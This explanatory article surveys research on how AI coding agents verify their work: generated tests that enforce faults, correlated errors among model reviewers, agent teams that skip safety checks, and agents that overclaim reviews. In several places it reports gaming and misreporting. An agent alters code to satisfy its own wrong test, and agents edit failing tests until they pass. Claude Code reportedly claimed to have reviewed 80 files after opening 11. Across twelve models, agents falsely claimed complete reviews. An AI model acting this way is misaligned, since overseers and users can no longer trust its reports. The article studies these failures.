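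Agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. According to Zeng and colleagues, the successful runs differed mainly in what they compared their work with. In a task on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent set of conformance tests from packages available on the machine and fixed the bugs they exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its work against only one existing program. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also lists poor self-verification among the frequent causes of failure on very long tasks.

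This evidence comes from reading records of runs, and nobody removed the tests to see what would happen. A more capable agent may both choose better comparisons and write better code. But in some runs, the agent's own test plainly did harm. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to satisfy a test it had written, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace.

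## Do generated tests find faults or approve them?

The test that misled Qwen 3.8 Max ran properly and gave a clear verdict, but the result it required was wrong. Software testers call the part of a test that states the correct result, usually an assertion, its oracle. The oracle problem is the problem of working out what the correct result should be, which a tester can't learn just by running the program.

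Suppose an agent writes this function, which gives the number of days in February:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The function is wrong for 2100. That year is divisible by 4, but a century year is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The agent calls the function for 2100, gets 29, and copies that number into a test:

```python
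def test_february_2100():
    assert days_in_february(2100) == 29
```

The test passes. Some months later, a developer notices the mistake and repairs the function:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 400 == 0 or (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0):
        return 29
    return 28
```

The function now correctly returns 28 for 2100, and the test fails. The developer must work out whether the fix or the test is wrong, and an agent that trusts the test may put the fault back. A test like this, which passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault, is a fault-enforcing test.

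### What happens when only passing tests survive

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify a test by running it on both the faulty code and the correct code:

| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing | Invalid |

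Whether a test is weak depends on the fault. A test that checks that February 2023 has 28 days can't reveal the century bug, but it would catch a later edit that made the function return 29 for every year.

Programs that generate tests commonly keep a test only if it passes on the code at hand. If that code contains a fault that nobody has noticed, the rule works as follows:

1. The model reads the faulty code and writes a test.
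2. The program runs the test on the same faulty code.
3. If the test fails, the program discards it or has the model revise it until it passes. This eliminates the invalid tests, but also every fault-revealing one.
4. If the test passes, the program keeps it. By definition, it is either weak or fault-enforcing.

The remaining tests detect none of the faults already in the code. Using a better model would not change this, because the program would also discard the better model's fault-revealing tests.

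The rule does have a practical justification, because most failing tests are bad tests. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, only 11–14% of the tests that still failed after several revisions revealed faults, and the rest were invalid. A developer who investigated every failure would look into about six to eight false alarms for each real fault.

### Faults seeded in real projects

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests enforce faults, using 145 past pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project's code) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They seeded 60,780 faults in the changed code, each a small edit such as replacing one comparison with another or altering a constant.

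They then discarded every fault that the project's own tests caught, since developers probably wouldn't have merged it. Some edits don't change what a program does, so they kept a fault only if a model, shown both versions, could write a test within eight attempts that distinguished them.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make the test pass. Tests that still fail at the end are usually discarded, but the researchers kept them so that they could count the ones that revealed faults. This produced 16,416 fault-test pairs.

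| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for SciPy's fault-enforcing tests is 8.4% to 26.2%), but the intervals for the two classes don't overlap in any project. If only the tests that pass on the faulty code were kept, as is usual, fault-enforcing tests would make up 21% of the kept tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

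The share of fault-revealing tests was low partly because of the procedure. The model had six turns to make each test pass, and it may have revised some tests that revealed a fault until they passed despite it. But the seeded faults were often simple, and the researchers kept only those that a model could detect, which would make the share too high.

In one SciPy example, the seeded fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model took even this error as intended behavior and wrote a test that required it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing ones. Even when tests that expected an error were excluded, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

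These percentages apply only when the code contains a fault that the project's own tests miss. If one change in twenty contained such a fault, about 0.4–0.8% of all generated tests would enforce it. The experiment used simple artificial faults and a small model, so the rates for real bugs and stronger models could be quite different.

### How long the wrong expectation lasts

Charoosaei and colleagues next inserted the same faults into each later version of the projects' code and reran the fault-enforcing tests. After up to 49 further pull requests, 83–91% of the tests still passed with their fault present. In almost all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault, so there was nothing left to test. Only seven of 2,480 pairs ended with a generated test detecting the fault. All seven were in pandas, and all occurred because later changes happened to make the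 faulty code crash.

This persistence is partly due to the simulation's design. Nobody read or corrected the generated tests, and a test that requires 29 days will keep requiring 29 days until someone edits it. But the result also shows that ordinary development around a fault rarely exposes it. The projects' own tests later detected the fault for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

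In a deliberately harsh experiment, the researchers let as many as 24 faults accumulate in the same code. Even then, the faults interfered with one another and made some of the tests fail in only 55 of 44,974 evaluations.

Generated tests can also weaken the safeguard that existing tests gave the agents using TestPrune. If some of a project's existing tests were written by a model and based on faulty code, an agent that runs them may reject a correct repair.

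### Models lean towards what the code does

The keep-if-it-passes rule is only one cause. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) left it out of an earlier experiment, reported in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They showed four models a piece of Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion (its oracle) was correct. Some of the code contained a seeded fault, but the right answer depended only on the intended behavior.

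All four models recognized fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. When shown the full class and its documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60.3% of the correct assertions if the code was correct and 46.6% if it was faulty. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 55.2% and 39.0%. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models judged assertions largely by what the code actually did.

However, the models also rejected more of the wrong assertions when the code was faulty. DeepSeek V3 rejected 81.1% of them when shown correct code and 96.1% when shown faulty code. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because faulty code made the models more likely to reject any assertion, rather than because they followed the code.

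GPT-4o-mini was more accurate when names in the tests gave clues about the intended behavior. When the researchers replaced the test and variable names in developer-written tests with meaningless ones such as "test0" and "var1", its accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.4 points, depending on how much of the code it saw. From a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath", the model can infer what the developer wanted, even if the code does something else.

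These models are now old, but newer work suggests the same. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) examines what happens when a model generates code before tests. According to Charoosaei and colleagues, it found that tests generated from faulty code inherited the faults, which lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14% on benchmarks of single functions.

### Test files with little to check

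A test can also miss faults because it hardly checks anything. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 test-file patches for assertions. The patches came from 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Banik and colleagues counted an oracle as strong if it compared a value with an expected one, checked for an error, a type or the presence of an item, or combined several such checks. They classed the following as weak:

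- no assertion at all
- only a check that a result exists
- only a check that something is true or false
- only a check that the code called some function
- only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output

By this count, 80.2% of the patches had a weak oracle or none. The main limitation is that a patch may contain only part of a test file. If an agent adds a line of set-up to a file that already has twenty good assertions, the patch counts as having no oracle. Newly created files avoid this problem because the patch contains the whole file. Among those, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure largely describes that one agent as it was in 2025.

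A strong oracle by this definition can still be wrong. An assertion that February 2100 has 29 days is false, but it would count as strong because it compares a value with an expected one. Conversely, a true-or-false check may be enough for a function that returns true or false. The counts show how much agents try to check with their tests, but not how many faults those tests would find.

### Performance fixes whose tests ignore performance

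Changes meant to make software faster allow a more direct comparison, because one can run the tests on the old, slow code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 performance fixes by six coding agents. The agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

Qi and colleagues then re-ran 30 merged fixes that had come with test changes. Of these, 18 delivered a real improvement, 3 improved performance less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. The tests for 28 of the fixes could run on the old code, and in 17 of those cases they passed there too. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance.

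For many tests, passing on both versions is the right behavior. A speed-up should leave the program's results unchanged, and a functional test can confirm that it did, but not that the program became faster. However, the functional tests also missed many changes in behavior. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in ways that the description did not mention. One fix replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which failed to find a key if someone had inserted the keys in descending order.

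Some tests did measure time but set a limit too loose to catch even large slowdowns. In one project, Copilot sped up a function that finds the common parent folder of a set of file paths, and added a test that allowed it 100 milliseconds for 100 paths. The old code needed about 41 microseconds. The test would still have passed if the function had become 2,000 times slower than it was before the fix.

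### Claude's tests compared with human ones

None of these studies shows that people write better tests than AI does. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) compared the two and found that tests by recent Claude models were no weaker than human ones. The main sample of Claude's tests came from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built from scratch over several weeks under Leith's direction. The human-written tests came from Django and pandas, two long-established Python projects.

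Leith assessed each test in several ways. One was to undo the code change that came with the test and check whether the test then failed. Another was to insert faults, either in the lines the change had touched or anywhere in the code the test ran. AI agents also scored the tests' design, and a person verified the flaws the agents rated critical.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (human) | pandas (human) |
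|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Seeded faults caught, in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Seeded faults caught, in any code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"No weaker" here means that any disadvantage is probably small. On the first measure, for example, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 points worse than Django's, at 95% confidence. Leith found similar results in two other open-source projects, Quay and AWX, where Claude's tests caught 44.8% and 58.8% of the faults seeded in the code they ran.

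In Quay, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. Charoosaei and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the earlier group, so tests by newer models might enforce fewer faults.

But the results probably differ mainly because the two studies measure different things. Leith's procedures start from the code as the developer committed it and check whether a test fails when that code is changed. A fault-enforcing test can do very well on such measures. For example, the test that requires 29 days for February 2100 enforces a bug, but it counts as effective because it fails when one undoes the change that added the function, leaving no function to call. It also counts as catching a seeded fault, because changing `== 0` to `!= 0` makes the function return 28 and the test fail.

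Both findings can therefore be true of the same tests. Claude's tests may protect existing behavior from later damage as well as human tests do, and still approve errors that were already in the code when Claude wrote the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether such tests would have enforced fewer of the faults.

The two situations also gave the models different information. Haiku had to test someone else's code, which the researchers had secretly broken. In Extractor, the same agent wrote both the program and the tests, and it had the user's instructions to work from. About 37% of the times it wrote or changed tests came after a bug fix, when it had just learned what the wrong behavior looked like. An expected result written with a known bug in mind is much less likely to repeat that bug.

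Leith's evidence covers only one programming language and one family of models, and most of the detail comes from one tool that Leith developed with Claude. It is still the strongest evidence here against the view that AI-written tests generally check little.

### Agents and people in the same projects

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison of what tests contain. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers found traces of a coding agent in 18,375 of them and treated the rest as human work, although some people may have used agents without leaving a trace.

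Using a fitted model, Milanese and colleagues estimate that 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests change test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones of the same size in a typical project. The pooled rates were nearly equal, at 60.1% for agents and 59.4% for people, but agents were more active in projects where test changes were less common.

The tests that agents added were much like human ones. Among tests with at least one assertion, agents' tests averaged 2.39 and human tests 2.36. Of all tests, 6.4% of agents' and 10.6% of humans' had no assertion. Part of that gap may exist because human tests more often called helper functions, and the researchers did not count assertions inside those.

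Banik and colleagues found that 80.2% of agents' patches had a weak oracle or none, while Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4% of agents' tests had no assertion. Both figures can be right because the studies measured different things. Banik and colleagues counted changes to test files, including small edits, and required a strong oracle, while Milanese and colleagues counted complete new tests and accepted any assertion. The samples also differ, since the Java study includes much newer agents and only merged work. The Java figures are the better guide to the tests that agents now add to projects, at least for that language.

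Milanese and colleagues measured the structure of tests and how much code they ran, but did not seed faults, so their results don't show whether the assertions are right. They found no difference in how well the two groups' tests covered changes to the program itself. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran a smaller share of the code they exercised, by 11.1 percentage points, but this result comes from only 11 projects.

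Agents added tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. A wrong expected value stays in a test until someone changes or deletes the test, so projects that rely heavily on agents may correct such tests more slowly, though nobody has measured this.

### Expected results from requirements

If generated tests approve faults because models take the expected results from the code, one remedy is to hide the code from the models. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from a widely used Java library. For each bug, they used the developers' fix to describe the correct behavior in plain language. Five models received that description and the outline of the function, but none of its code, and wrote a program to produce the expected results.

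Ma and Eisty compared these results with their own reading of the requirement and with the behavior of the actual library.

| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the library |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the library, as one would hope. But the differences were only about two or three points, and ten bugs are too few to draw firm conclusions. There was also little room for a larger gap, because the researchers' reading of the requirement agreed with the library in 95.8% of cases.

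Even the best model gave the wrong expected result in about one case in nine. Tests built on a model's expected results can reveal faults that a test copied from the code would approve, but when those results are wrong, the tests raise false alarms on correct code. Performance varied widely by task. All five models handled a time zone bug perfectly, but none did well on a bug that required counting digits to choose a number format.

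The set-up was also unusually favorable because the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the fix, so it described the behavior that the original developers had got wrong. An ordinary specification for `days_in_february` might say only that the function should handle leap years. A model would then have to supply the rule about centuries itself, and if it omitted the rule from the function, it could easily omit it from the test too.

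## Does a second reviewer do better?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a piece of work. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of what the first one missed, and 4% of the errors (0.20 × 0.20) get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second review adds nothing and 20% still get through.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. With *m* for the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* for the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical),

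share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ*·*m*(1 − *m*)

At a correlation of 0.4, the pair in the example misses about 10% of errors, half as many as one reviewer but two and a half times as many as two independent reviewers would miss. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of correct work, and either can send work back, the pair sends back nearly 10% of correct work.

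### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The rules often require them to check independently, so that neither tells the other what to expect. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes two studies by a team in Australia that tested whether this works.

In the first, observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these, but the check was fully independent for only 1.0%. For the other 92.5%, the first nurse shared information with the second, such as the drug's name. The researchers call this priming.

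There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without, under a broad definition of error that included departures from hospital procedure. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. So the study found no significant benefit, though it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

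Double checks had better results when nurses chose to make them. Where policy left the decision to nurses, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. The difference was significant, even though almost all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps nurses asked for a second check when they had a reason to doubt a dose. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

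The second study tested independent checks directly in a randomized simulation. The researchers planted errors in sets of medicines, and 82 nurses worked through the sets both alone and in pairs that had to check independently. The last column below shows what two nurses would have caught if each had done as well as a nurse working alone and their misses had been independent.

| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses, separate checks | Two nurses, if misses were independent |
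|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Independent checks helped overall but achieved only about half of the possible gain. Experienced nurses came close to the ideal figure, but the second check made no significant difference for less experienced nurses.

Westbrook attributes the shortfall to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task. Nurses were about 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in a pair than when checking alone. Even if this were true of both nurses in every pair, two independent checks would still have caught about 84% of the errors, so the nurses probably also tended to miss the same ones.

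Other evidence on double checks is limited. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, and only one of the three good-quality ones linked double checks to fewer errors. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months.

Nurses tend to leave out the step of a double check that most needs to be independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses at a British children's hospital carried out 11 of the 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but independently recalculated the dose in only 30% of cases. A nurse who only reads over a colleague's calculation can easily repeat a mistake in it.

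### Models make the same mistakes

AI models that work separately can't loaf in quite this way, but they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

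*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more extreme results on a narrower subject. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best model alone got 90.5% right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the *n* correlated ones:

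effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

The average correlation between two models' errors (*ρ*) was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can't raise that number above 1/*ρ*, which is about 2.6 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for judges whose errors are equally correlated.

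A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. But shared difficulty explained only 7–14% of the gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items.

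A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check product labels for online shops. Together they did better than any single judge, although they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If reviewers' misses were correlated to the same degree, the pair in the opening example would miss 12.5% of errors if both came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different families, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

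### Favoring one's own, or sharing the same error

Researchers often use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to approve its own work too readily. Early measurements exaggerated this bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. The bias also does not always appear. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

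A judge can also miss errors by related models without favoring them, because it makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of another model, the judge. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Hiding the author's name from a reviewer might prevent favoritism, but the reviewer would still miss the mistakes it shares with the author.

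The broadest comparison of reviewers is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with each model judging its own answers, those of its family and those of other families. To score a reviewer, they calculated

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain is the improvement that would come from drawing new answers until the reviewer accepted one. For the agent that is right 80% of the time, the gain is 15.1 points with the good check described earlier and 1.3 points with the poor check.

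Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Besides shared errors, this pattern may arise partly because a strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than those of the weaker models it also reviews, and partly because the reasoning models had often checked their answers before submitting them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

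### What a different model adds

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports detection and false alarm rates separately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, and three reviewers then examined the same solutions. Each reviewer saw the problem and up to the last 2,000 characters of the solution. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the criticism and could revise once.

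| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite itself | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Flash-Lite caught the most errors, but it also rejected more than a third of its own correct answers, which is the opposite of self-preference. These false alarms did little damage because it changed only three of the 18 correct answers it rejected, though all three became wrong.

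The different model, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, caught fewer errors but was the only reviewer to produce a significant improvement. Its criticism led to a correction in 12 of the 27 wrong answers it flagged (44%), compared with 9 of 41 (22%) for self-review. In this experiment, the different model helped because its objections were more selective and more useful, not because it found errors that Flash-Lite couldn't detect.

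The advantage over self-review is uncertain, since a difference of six problems in 100 could be due to chance. The two reviewers also differ in ability, not only in model family, and a reviewer that solves a problem can include the solution in its criticism. Llama-3.1-8B also comes from another family, but it could solve almost none of the problems and changed no answers.

### What a fresh context adds

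A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether removing that history helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song inserted 150 errors into them. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions.

| What the reviewer could see | Inserted errors found | Findings that matched an inserted error |
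|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Full conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Original instructions and the finished work, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all the alternatives. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the full-conversation review because most of the findings recorded for it also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. On a measure that combines the last two columns, the fresh session was still significantly better than a second review in the same conversation, but not significantly better than a single review.

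This fits Tsui's finding that models with reasoning training had almost no blind spot for errors placed in their own replies. But Song's test may understate the value of a fresh context, because the inserted errors did not come from the model's own reasoning. When a model misreads a task, the misreading stays in its conversation. A new session would remove it, though the same model could misread the task again.

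Every piece contained errors, so the experiment can't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms about correct work. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real problems that Song had not inserted.

### Review agents on real pull requests

Software projects already use agents as reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) say in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that the reviewer and author often come from the same provider. Their errors may well be correlated as a result.

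Chowdhury and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They conclude that review agents should support human reviewers and not replace them.

Merge rates are weak evidence for that advice, though it may be sound, because a reviewer that finds a serious fault should make a merge less likely. People may also comment on the more promising pull requests and neglect the others. About 20% of the pull requests with only agent comments were still open, compared with 10% of those with only human comments.

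Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the agents' comments for words that indicate a substantial problem, such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. In 60.2% of the 98 requests closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments contained such a word. They take this as a sign that unhelpful comments contributed to the rejections. But they didn't examine the merged requests, where the comments may have been just as unhelpful. A useful comment also might not contain any of the words they searched for.

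The study gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. An analysis it cites found that developers addressed 60% of review comments from humans but only 0.9–19.2% of those from agents, depending on the agent. A review agent that finds real errors will achieve little if developers ignore its comments that often.

### Agents in teams

When several agents share a task, each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

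With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's ability did not predict how well its teams would do.

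Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. In some teams the programmers reviewed one another's work, in others each had a separate reviewer, and in others the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to test the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either.

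Results were much better when one programmer was the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The most reliable remedy was to have a safety lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

To find out why, they had another model read the records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points. Adjusting for discovery as well reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 3.9.

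The largest drop came at the last step, which suggests that failing to act on problems mattered more than failing to notice them. But the steps are hard to separate, because an agent can only fix a problem it has found. The model that read the records knew each run's final result, which could have influenced its notes even though it was told to rely only on quotations. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

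Because the two goals conflict, a team that caught fewer sepsis cases usually spent less, so a low score may reflect a different priority rather than an overlooked error. The experiment is good evidence that teams neglect safety checks, but it doesn't measure how often their reviews catch errors.

### What outside facts add

In the sepsis experiment, outside facts came from testing the complete program on real data. Adjusting for these tests reduced the gap between teams and single agents by about a quarter. This is only indirect evidence, because the agents chose whether to test, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways.

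TestPrune is a more direct case. It selected existing tests, which reflect the original developers' knowledge, and agents solved more issues with them. But the agents also had instructions on when to run the tests, so the developers' knowledge may not explain the whole gain.

None of these experiments varied only whether the reviewer had outside facts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* argues that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to sources such as the text of the law), not from consensus. Its voting results support the point about consensus but do not measure how much grounding would help.

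## Do agents report checks they never ran?

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune in July 2026, retells a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go through 80 files, flag the problems in each and fix what it could. The agent said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

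An agent that writes "all tests pass" may have honestly run a weak test, like the one that requires 29 days for February 2100. It may also have run no test, or run a good test, seen it fail and edited it until it passed. A weak test can still catch some errors, unlike one that never ran. In the last case, the original test worked, but the agent discarded its result.

### How a grader can reward a false report

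Suppose a developer trains an agent to review files, and the grader sees only the final report. The grader gives 1 to a report that claims the agent read every file and 0.5 to one that admits some remain unread. The table shows eight invented attempts at the same review. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, as in GRPO. In the last two columns, the grader also sees which files the agent opened and gives 0 to a false claim.

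| Attempts | Score, report only | Advantage | Score, report and record | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 read every file and say so | 1 | +0.125 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 4 read some files and claim to have read all | 1 | +0.125 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 2 read some files and admit it | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.5 | +0.125 |

If the grader sees only the report, training reinforces a false claim to have run a check as much as a true one, and it discourages agents from admitting they skipped the check. The false claim also takes less work, so a penalty for long runs would favor it over the true one.

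An agent can also earn a reward by altering a test if the grader only checks whether the tests pass in the agent's own copy of the project. SWE-bench avoids this by running its own tests on a clean copy.

OpenAI has said that its model o3 made false claims about its own actions because its graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites this account and adds another that could hold even if the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, its rewards would have been the same whether they depended on doing the work or on reporting it. False reports would appear only later, on longer tasks. The paper's experiments don't test either explanation.

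### Reviews that leave files unopened

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full, and the prompt asked it to explain what its review had covered. A file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file reached the model.

Despite this lenient rule, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. They covered every file in the other 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, more than half of such claims were false. A claim of complete review could therefore raise the probability that the agent had opened every file from 32% to at most 47%.

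The models differed in how they handled the gap.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: complete review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
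| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that covered every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

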